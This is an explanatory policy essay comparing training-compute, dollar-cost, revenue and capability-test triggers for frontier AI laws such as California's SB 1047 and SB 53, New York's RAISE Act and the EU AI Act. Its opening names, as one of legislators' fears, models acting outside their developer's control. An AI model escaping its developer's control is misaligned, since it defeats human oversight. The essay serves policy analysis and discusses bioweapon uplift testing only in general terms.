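# Training cost and capability tests as triggers for AI regulation

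## What a regulatory trigger must do, and the case for counting operations

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence mostly aim at the few most capable general-purpose models, which legislators fear could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, or could act outside their developer's control. Such a law needs a rule that separates those models from the many others trained every year. This rule is called a trigger or threshold, and a model that meets it is a covered model. Since 2023, most legislators have based the trigger on the amount of arithmetic used in training. The two alternatives with serious support have been a minimum training cost in dollars and tests of what the finished model can do.

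Choosing a trigger is hard because nobody can directly measure a model's danger until the model is finished. But some of the duties legislators want to impose, such as protecting a model from theft during training, only make sense before then. So a trigger usually has to rest on a quantity that a developer can count early and that correlates with danger closely enough to be useful. Most of the argument is about how close that correlation must be.

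### Operations, compute and effective compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. This total is often confused with speed, the number of operations per second. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second" while comparing legal thresholds.

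*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip that developers have widely used for training. One A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations, the usual American threshold, would take about 10,000 of these chips a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

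A developer can work out the number of operations before training starts. For an ordinary language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. They use six because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to process and four more to learn from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the American threshold.

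Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms, so that two models with the same effective compute should be about equally capable, even if they were trained years apart. Heim and Koessler think it is a better proxy for risk than the raw count of operations, but much harder to measure. None of the laws below uses it.

### The lines in current law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first threshold, requiring companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat California's definition almost word for word. In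 Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used the same figure in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft differs in exempting any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whatever the size of its model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Training compute line | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
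| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Above 10^26, with revenue above $50 million | Large developers, on much the same definition as the states' |
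| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25, as a presumption | No revenue tier |

In the three states, any developer above the threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers that also meet the revenue test must publish and follow a safety framework and assess "catastrophic risk". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived text of the statute, defines this risk in terms of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit from 2028.

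The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A model trained with more than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and secure the model against theft. The underlying standard is capability, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

The laws also have to settle which operations count. The American state laws add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. The EU's recitals also mention synthetic data generation. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training alone, and that fine-tuning adds little compute. Their 2024 figures put it at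 around 1% usually and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They add that outside companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so every variant would need a fresh count. They accept that later enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they would rely on testing the model to catch that gain.

### What makes a good trigger

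Heim and Koessler judge training compute by six properties, which can also be used to judge other triggers. The quantity should track risk. It should be simple and cheap to measure, and available before training and release. A developer should not be able to lower it without also lowering the model's capability. Outsiders should be able to check it, ideally without seeing trade secrets. It should rise with the developer's resources, so that the burden falls on companies that can bear it.

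*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds three practical tests to the basic requirement that a threshold fit the purpose of its law: determination time (when the quantity first becomes known), measurability and external verifiability. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill whose final version paired the operation count with a $100 million cost floor. The report uses an earlier New York law on AI to show why verifiability matters. If regulated companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not.

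California's SB 53 makes these tests part of a required yearly review of its own definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the reviewers must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex the determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

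No quantity does well on every test. Heim and Koessler describe a trade-off between legal certainty, which favours things that are easy to count, and good targeting, which favours things closer to the actual risk. They propose that a crude metric should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator, and that burdensome or final duties should wait for better evidence.

### The California report's four kinds of threshold

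Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure, and take an example of each from older regulation:

- Developer-level thresholds look at the company, for instance its head count. American workplace-safety rules exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from some record-keeping.
- Cost-level thresholds look at what went into the model: money, data, energy or compute. The Clean Air Act's permit rules, which start at 100 or 250 tons of emissions a year, are the parallel.
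- Model-level thresholds look at the model's own properties, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The federal limit on lead in children's products rests on laboratory tests in a similar way.
- Impact-level thresholds look at reach. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

Training compute is therefore the same kind of measure as dollar cost and a different kind from capability tests, but legislators have used it as a proxy for capability.

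The report's main advice is to begin with the purpose of the law. A law meant to shelter start-ups can reasonably use company size as its trigger, whereas one against misuse of a dangerous ability should use test results for that ability. The report advises against generic company measures, because a small firm can build an influential model (its example is DeepSeek) and a huge firm in another industry may only be trying AI out. It says compute "should not be used alone" and works best, if legislators use it at all, as an inexpensive first screen. It still suggests that compute may be the most attractive of the cost-level measures, since dollar cost and dataset size are hard to compare across developers. It considers capability tests and measures of impact promising but not ready, mainly because nobody has settled which evaluations deserve trust. Whatever legislators choose, the report recommends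 that they keep the power to replace the metric as well as change the threshold.

SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, describes it as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. The bill's heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue, but its lighter ones depend on compute alone.

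### The case for compute

Defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute is an imperfect measure of risk. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. A threshold will therefore cover some harmless models and miss some harmful ones.

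Heim and Koessler argue that a training compute threshold should act as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. A model above the threshold would go through capability tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. A regulator may ask for some precautions in the meantime, provided that the developer can drop them if the tests find nothing. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does. On this view, the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger matters only if some other quantity would make a better first filter.

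Compute has a clear advantage in timing because developers can estimate it before training begins. Large training runs cost so much that companies already make these estimates carefully for their budgets. A developer who knows in advance that a model will exceed the threshold can tighten security before there is a model to steal. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release.

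Training compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, which is roughly the law's purpose. A developer might lower a benchmark score without changing much else about the model. Better algorithms let later developers reach the same capability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler class as ordinary technical progress rather than evasion. The distinction is fair as a matter of motive, but a regulator concerned about the capability has the same problem whether or not the developer intended to avoid the rule.

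Heim and Koessler would verify compute use through the companies that rent out computing power, which can see how much a customer uses without seeing the data or the model's design. Bommasani and colleagues are more guarded, because checking compute may require monitoring the developer's computing resources, whereas an outsider may be able to rerun a risk evaluation. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written for the AI policy publication Transformer soon after the SB 1047 veto, argues that cheating is unlikely to be common, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught.

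The essay's main argument concerns smaller developers. It argues that if legislators dropped compute thresholds and relied on dangerous-capability tests alone, every new model would need those tests, which are slow and expensive. The largest companies could afford them but many start-ups could not, and most of the testing would be done on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. With a compute threshold, a start-up can do one multiplication to find that it has no obligations. This argument was still in dispute in June 2026, when Yo Shavit defended FLOP thresholds as a protection for smaller models and Joshua Achiam criticised them. Both have worked at OpenAI. California's legislators had taken a position close to Shavit's. In the findings of SB 53, they wrote of avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier", but added that such companies' models may one day pose catastrophic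 risk and need further legislation.

A fixed threshold may not protect small developers for long. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note, counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Transformer proposes raising the threshold slowly, as each generation of models passes its tests. Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise it if models just above it prove harmless or if it starts to cover companies with modest means, and to lower it if better algorithms bring dangerous abilities within reach of smaller training runs.

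A compute threshold protects small developers largely because computing is expensive. By Heim and Koessler's deliberately optimistic estimate, the final training run for a model at 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, compared with $7 million at 10^25, excluding staff and earlier experiments. But the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled roughly every two years, so a threshold fixed at 10^26 covers developers with less and less money.

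## Triggers set by the dollar cost of training

A dollar-cost trigger applies a law to a model when the computing used to train it costs more than a stated sum. The best-known example is the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. New York enacted a similar threshold in December 2025 and repealed it three months later, and American legislators have since preferred triggers based on a company's revenue.

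### SB 1047's clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". A model had to meet both conditions, so whichever was harder to meet at a given time would have determined which models the law covered.

Developers were to calculate the cost from the number of operations in the training run and the average market price of cloud computing when training began, not from what they actually spent. A company that owned its chips would therefore get the same figure as one that rented them, and either could calculate it in advance. Developers made the estimate themselves, and the bill required only that it be reasonable.

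Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, had its own threshold. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, and responsibility then passed to whoever had done the fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis for a June hearing, raised a serious problem with any threshold this high. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, someone could alter a model for less than a millionth of its original training cost.

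The final wording made this worse. The original developer remained responsible for "covered model derivatives", but the definition included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded the cheap modifications that had worried the committee. This looks like a drafting error, because the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document supporting the bill, describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model.

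### Why the sponsors added a dollar figure

The bill that the state Senate passed on May 21, 2024 had no dollar floor. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models of similar performance. Amendments on June 5 removed the performance clause and added the $100 million floor. At the June hearing, the Assembly committee proposed letting a state agency revise the operation counts, but not the dollar figure, from 2027. Legislators added the $10 million condition for fine-tuning before the final vote in August. Both sums would have risen each year with California consumer prices, starting in 2026.

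The floor was mainly meant to reassure start-ups. The Assembly committee wrote that there was much "misconception" about the bill, and that it would affect only models costing over $100 million to train, a figure that only the legislature could change. Supporters likewise stressed in their summary that anyone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of computing would have no obligations. Founders will know whether their company can spend $100 million on one training run, even though they may not know how many operations a future model will need.

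Fixing the dollar amount in the statute also addressed the fear that a future regulator would lower the operation count until it covered ordinary companies. With the dollar floor in place, lowering the count would have had little effect, as the arithmetic below shows.

### What $100 million buys

For illustration, a chip that averages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, including the time it spends waiting for data, performs 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 69 million chip-hours, and its cost would depend on the hourly rent per chip.

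| Rent per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Smallest model covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 |

When chip time costs more than $1.44 an hour, the operation count alone determines which models the law covers. Below that price, the dollar floor determines coverage, and the smallest covered model gets larger as chips get cheaper. For fine-tuned models, this happens only below about 48 cents an hour.

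The table also shows that the agency could have done little to widen the law. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the operation threshold from 10^26 to the EU's 10^25 would have added only models trained with between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. At $1 an hour, it would have added none. The agency could always have narrowed the law by raising the threshold.

The amount of computing needed to reach the floor would probably have grown over time. If the price of an operation falls by 30% a year, close to the trend Heim and Koessler report, and inflation raises the $100 million floor by 3% a year, then after three years the floor is about $109 million and an operation costs 34% of what it did. If $100 million bought 10^26 operations at the outset, a model would now need about 3.2 × 10^26 to be covered. Better algorithms would also have made models just under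 the floor more capable.

Indexing the dollar threshold to consumer prices did not prevent this, because consumer prices rise while the price of computing tends to fall. Indexing it to the price of computing would have kept it at the same amount of computing, but would have made it, in effect, a second threshold based on the number of operations. So a legislature has to choose whether to fix the dollar amount or the amount of computing, and if it fixes the dollar amount, the law exempts increasingly powerful models.

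In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, so the operation threshold and the dollar floor nearly coincided. It added that no existing model met the operation count. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10^25. Under Heim and Koessler's deliberately optimistic estimate of $70 million, the dollar floor would have been the stricter condition from the start.

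An actual training run, however, suggests a cost above $100 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, and it assumed a rental price of $2 an hour. The model's size and the amount of training data imply that the run used roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency and rental price, 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million. The three estimates differ by a factor of more than two, with some below $100 million and some above it. Two honest developers could therefore have disagreed about whether similar models crossed the $100 million line, depending on the chips and prices they assumed.

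Chip rents can also rise when demand outruns supply, and a rise would have brought more training runs under SB 1047. In the illustrative case, an increase from $1.40 to $1.80 an hour raises the cost of a run of 10^26 operations from $97 million to $125 million. A company that started training after the increase would be covered, even if a competitor that had started the same run earlier was exempt. SB 1047 fixed the price at the start of training, so a change partway through a run would not have altered a model's status. An earlier draft referred more loosely to prices "at the time of training".

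### What counts as the cost of training

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, or 2.79 million chip-hours at $2 each. The company noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and data, and did not measure what DeepSeek had spent on chips. It is a fair estimate of the cost of renting chips for one successful run, but a poor guide to what a newcomer would need to spend to produce the same model.

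SB 1047 used the same narrow measure of cost. It counted the cost of the computing "used to train" a model but had no rule for failed runs, small experiments that settled the design, or computing used to produce synthetic training data. Foley & Lardner noted that spending on better training data did not count either. A developer near the cost threshold could buy better data, get a more accurate model and stay exempt.

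The cost of the final training run is a sensible rough measure of a model's capability, because a company's spending on salaries and abandoned projects reveals little about how capable any one model is. The cost of the final run is a much weaker measure of whether the developer can afford to comply. A company could spend a billion dollars a year on research, use what it learned to train a model for $90 million, and qualify for an exemption meant for start-ups.

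The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses a broader measure, "AI-related development expenditures". These include everything a company pays to develop, train, fine-tune, modify, secure or evaluate AI, however its accountants record the expense. The definition would cover research and failed training runs. But it measures spending across a company's whole AI programme over three years, so it cannot identify a particular model.

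The choice of cost measure also affected the penalties in SB 1047. In June the bill set fines at up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for repeat violations. The final version kept the percentages but applied them only to the market price of the training compute. For a model that just met the floor, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. If chips had become cheaper, the maximum fine for a model of a given size would have fallen.

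### Newsom's objection and the reply to it

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom treated both cost and size as poor guides to danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis of the successor bill, reprints the main passages. Newsom argued that focusing only on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

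DeepSeek-V3 appeared three months later and gave some support to the argument about small models. It performed about as well as much more expensive systems, with roughly a thirtieth of the training operations that SB 1047 required for coverage. A developer can therefore reach strong general performance for well under $100 million. Newsom had suggested that a cheaper model might also be as dangerous as the best models of the day, which DeepSeek-V3's performance does not establish.

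Defenders of a high floor can reply that dangerous abilities should normally appear first in the most expensive models, so a law covering only those models would give the government early warning and some time to act before cheaper models caught up. On this view, the floor would be tolerable if the delay was long enough. This seems right if progress is gradual, but relying on it is much less safe if a new training method suddenly makes a dangerous ability cheap. SB 1047 was poorly suited to a sudden change because only the legislature could lower the dollar figure. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to amend the law if models of 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and proved dangerous.

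The complaint about settings and sensitive data is less persuasive for SB 1047, which dealt with mass casualties and very large losses. A stolen model could contribute to either without anyone having deployed it in a hospital or a bank. A year later, Newsom himself signed SB 53, which also selects models by their training compute and ignores where people use them. The bills differ most in the burden they place on developers. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer wrongly covered by the trigger now faces a lighter burden.

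### From training cost to company revenue

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a trigger much like SB 1047's. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes two conditions for a frontier model: more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, the developer would estimate the cost, as in California, this time from published cloud prices.

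The New York version also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to a client alert on JD Supra, a model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. This rule was meant to catch models that cost little to train but inherited much of their ability. But the duties applied only to "large developers", who had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Anyone who had trained an ordinary frontier model had already spent that much, so the $100 million threshold mattered only for distillers. It exempted a start-up that spent $6 million distilling someone else's model, but covered the same model if a large laboratory made it.

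Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both the $100 million floor and the distillation rule. They replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test of $500 million a year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that fewer developers now count as large. But the lower tier became wider, because any model trained with more than 10^26 operations is now a frontier model, regardless of cost.

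Until July 2025, California's SB 53 relied on the operation count alone and had no revenue test. The Assembly committee's analysis that month cited a warning by Bommasani and colleagues that monetary cost is hard to compare across developers, so the committee did not return to SB 1047's floor on training cost. Instead, it added a condition of $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its proposal for transparency rules. The stated aim was again to avoid burdening smaller start-ups.

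By September the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis from that month, lists the increase among several concessions to the bill's opponents, along with the removal of mandatory audits and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The same amendments created the tier of lighter duties. The July version would have imposed no duties on developers with less than $100 million in revenue. The changes therefore relieved companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million of the heavier duties, but gave companies below $100 million slightly more to do than in July.

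Revenue is in most respects a better measure than training cost for sparing small firms. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts training, and an outsider can check the figure against accounts without learning anything about the model. Revenue also doesn't depend on the price of chips. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue too, so a large corporation cannot avoid the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. SB 1047 would have exempted a company with billions in sales if its model cost $90 million to train.

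But revenue measures sales, and a laboratory can pay for a very large training run with investors' money. SB 1047 would have fully covered a laboratory that raised $3 billion, had no product, and spent $150 million on computing for a single model. SB 53 gives the same laboratory only the lighter duties. The old floor was more sensible in this case, because a company able to spend $150 million on one run is hardly small. The revenue test also lags, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose sales jump from $200 million to $2 billion in one year does not count as large until the following January.

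The FRONTIER Act combines revenue and spending thresholds. A frontier developer counts as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A higher tier, subject to outside assessment by licensed organisations, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Because a developer must meet both conditions, a laboratory with no revenue still stays outside the large tier however much it spends. Requiring only one condition would bring in such a laboratory once it spent $1 billion, but would also bring in every frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue, including some that spend far less than $1 billion.

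## Triggers set by what a model can do

A capability trigger applies a law to any model that performs at a stated level or can do a stated dangerous task. Supporters argue that legislators worry about what models can do, so the law should test for that instead of inferring it from the size of a training run or a company's accounts. Two models that offer the same help to someone building a weapon would then be subject to the same requirements, whatever they cost to make.

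This argument has gained force as developers have found ways to improve models without larger training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that governments had mostly expected advanced AI to come from more pretraining, while companies were turning to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, adds that a developer can derive a small model from a strong one by distillation, by pruning (deleting parts of the network) or by quantization (storing its numbers less precisely). Equally capable models may therefore face different rules. Even leading models can fall below the American threshold. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most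 of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The hard part is writing the test, and people have tried several quite different ways of doing it.

### Performance equal to a given training run

Early drafts of SB 1047 combined the operation count with a performance clause. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March draft, describes a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or one that a developer could reasonably expect to have "similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks. A developer who used a tenth of the computing to match the performance of a 10^26-operation model would still have had to comply.

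The strictness of the clause depended on whether it contained the words "in 2024". The committee noted that these words had been left in the definition by mistake and that the bill's author had agreed to remove them. But Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a supporter's commentary on the June amendments, still described the clause as a comparison with what 10^26 operations could have achieved in 2024. With the date, the threshold stays at one level of ability, and the computing needed to reach it falls as algorithms improve. If that amount fell to a third of its previous level each year, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would be enough by 2026 and one of 3.7 × 10^24 by 2027. Without the date, a developer in 2027 would compare its model with others trained that year on 10^26 operations, and the clause would cover only unusually efficient developers.

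Legislators deleted the clause in June 2024, when they added the $100 million floor. Mowshowitz blames industry lobbying and false claims about the bill. But developers had a reasonable complaint. The draft required them to certify, before training and under penalty of perjury, whether they could rule out dangerous abilities in a covered model. To know whether a model was covered, they would have had to predict its performance before training it, on benchmarks the bill did not name, and then decide how close counted as "similar".

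The clause also conflicted with what supporters were telling start-ups. A campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, stated that the models covered by the bill, including those with similar capabilities, would cost over $100 million to train. That would soon have become false if the clause kept its date. At the rate of progress assumed above, matching a $100 million training run from 2024 would have cost about $11 million two years later, even without cheaper chips.

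Mowshowitz replies that developers of harmless models could easily have claimed a limited duty exemption under the bill by showing that their models were no more capable than ones already known to be safe. This would have removed most of the burden on small companies, but they would still have had to work out that the law covered them and then file for the exemption. A trigger based only on the number of training operations lets them skip both steps.

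### A fixed benchmark score

Writing a number into the law removes the doubt about what "similar" means. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) describes an American advocacy group's proposal for a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems. One of the draft's criteria was a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Larsen explained that the group had set the threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best openly available model, because regulating anything weaker seemed pointless when people could use Llama 2 instead.

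Bleys, a commenter on the proposal, objected that dozens of fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 already scored above 70% on MMLU and were nowhere near dangerous. A model that met any one of the draft's criteria would fall under the licensing authority, so a low MMLU threshold would have covered all of these copies. Bleys predicted that progress would soon make the threshold obsolete, and Larsen had already accepted that the group might raise it before any law passed.

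According to scores collected by the newsletter Understanding AI, the best model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. Once every serious model scores around 90%, the exam can no longer separate the leaders from cheaper imitators, and raising the threshold doesn't help.

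A harder test may postpone this only briefly. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems designed to be far harder than ordinary exams. Benjamin Todd, who reviewed recent AI forecasts in October 2026, had expected models to score 32% by the end of that year, a more optimistic forecast than most. They reached 94% by September. A legislator who had trusted his forecast and set a threshold at 50% would have expected it to cover nobody in 2026.

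### Distance from the best models

The EU AI Act compares models with one another instead of setting fixed scores. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 51 treats a model that matches them as posing systemic risk. According to the Center for Data Innovation's summary, a provider can rebut the presumption at 10^25 operations by demonstrating that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. When the Commission designates a model itself, it uses criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business users.

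This is a sensible use of a crude measure. The provider has to show that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is behind the frontier, while the Commission has to justify including a model below that threshold. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, whereas California's SB 53 only requires an annual review. But the Act doesn't set a margin or specify a benchmark, so a provider can't tell from the text how far behind its model must be.

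The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how a regulator could put a number on that distance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes about the organisation, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a standard version of that method, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

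1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Researchers estimate all these values together, so they can place a model that took only recent tests on the same scale as one that took only old ones, provided that enough other models took both. An index of this kind can therefore outlast any single benchmark.

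In November 2026, Epoch AI gave the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 174. It had earlier put the trend at about 14 points a year. A threshold at 160 would therefore reach about one year behind the frontier, since (174 − 160) / 14 = 1. What happens next depends on whether legislators fix the score or the distance. If the trend continues:

| | Best model | A threshold fixed at 160 reaches back | A threshold 14 points behind the best |
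|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 174 | 1 year | 160 |
| Late 2027 | 188 | 2 years | 174 |
| Late 2028 | 202 | 3 years | 188 |

The fixed score covers more developers over time, much as a fixed operation count does. With the fixed distance, the number of covered models may stay small, but the law will barely cover the 2026 record holder a year later and will soon stop covering it, even though the model is no less dangerous. Larsen's argument about Llama 2 partly defends this, because there is little point in regulating a model when anyone can download an equally good one. The defence fails if the models that have moved ahead are all closed, because their developers can still refuse dangerous requests. A weaker model that anyone can download and modify may then be the greater risk.

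The same gap in points also represents less time when progress speeds up. At 20 points a year, a 14-point gap is a little over eight months.

In 2023, Bleys suggested a similar rule that would set the threshold at a percentage of the best model's performance. An agency would choose the metrics and percentages once a year, after consulting the large laboratories, and could act sooner in an emergency. A percentage is a poor fit for an index like Epoch's, which has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would change the percentages even though the models were the same, but it would not change the gaps in points between them.

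Somebody must also run the official index. Anthropic has built its own version for internal use, drawing on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and *Epoch AI* notes that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Faisal reports that the most advanced system in Anthropic's recently published data is one it uses only internally. A competitor may therefore be unable to tell whether it is a year behind the frontier.

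### Tests for a particular danger

General benchmarks measure danger only indirectly. A law can instead cover models that make a specific dangerous act easier. The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 took this approach by defining a "hazardous capability", which helped determine what the developer of a covered model had to do. A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of these harms includes mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

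Researchers call the extra help that a model provides its uplift. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one way to measure uplift for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the success rates. Some AI companies have published safety frameworks built on the same idea, which name in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and deploy biological weapons.

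This design comes closest to what worries legislators, and it is also the most expensive. Suppose 5 of 40 novices succeed without the model, and 10 of another 40 succeed with it. The model appears to have doubled the success rate, from 12.5% to 25%. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +29 percentage points. The trial can't distinguish a very dangerous model from a useless one, and a court would have trouble deciding whether the developer had crossed a legal threshold. Larger groups would narrow the range, but testers would need to recruit them for each kind of danger and repeat the trial as models improve.

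The comparison also needs a baseline, and the drafters of SB 1047 changed theirs. At first they measured a model's uplift against a world in which nobody had access to any covered model. By that standard, a developer could be held responsible for help that people could already get from other covered models that had qualified as safe. The June amendments included those exempt models in the baseline, a change that Mowshowitz welcomed. The new baseline is fairer to developers, and it also means that a model's measured uplift can shrink over time simply because other models have improved.

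Capability triggers are also hard to apply because a model's abilities can change after release. SB 1047's definition included abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, so a developer would have had to test for what those experts might add. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risks, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that governments and companies expect of them. By then, 16 AI companies had signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit.

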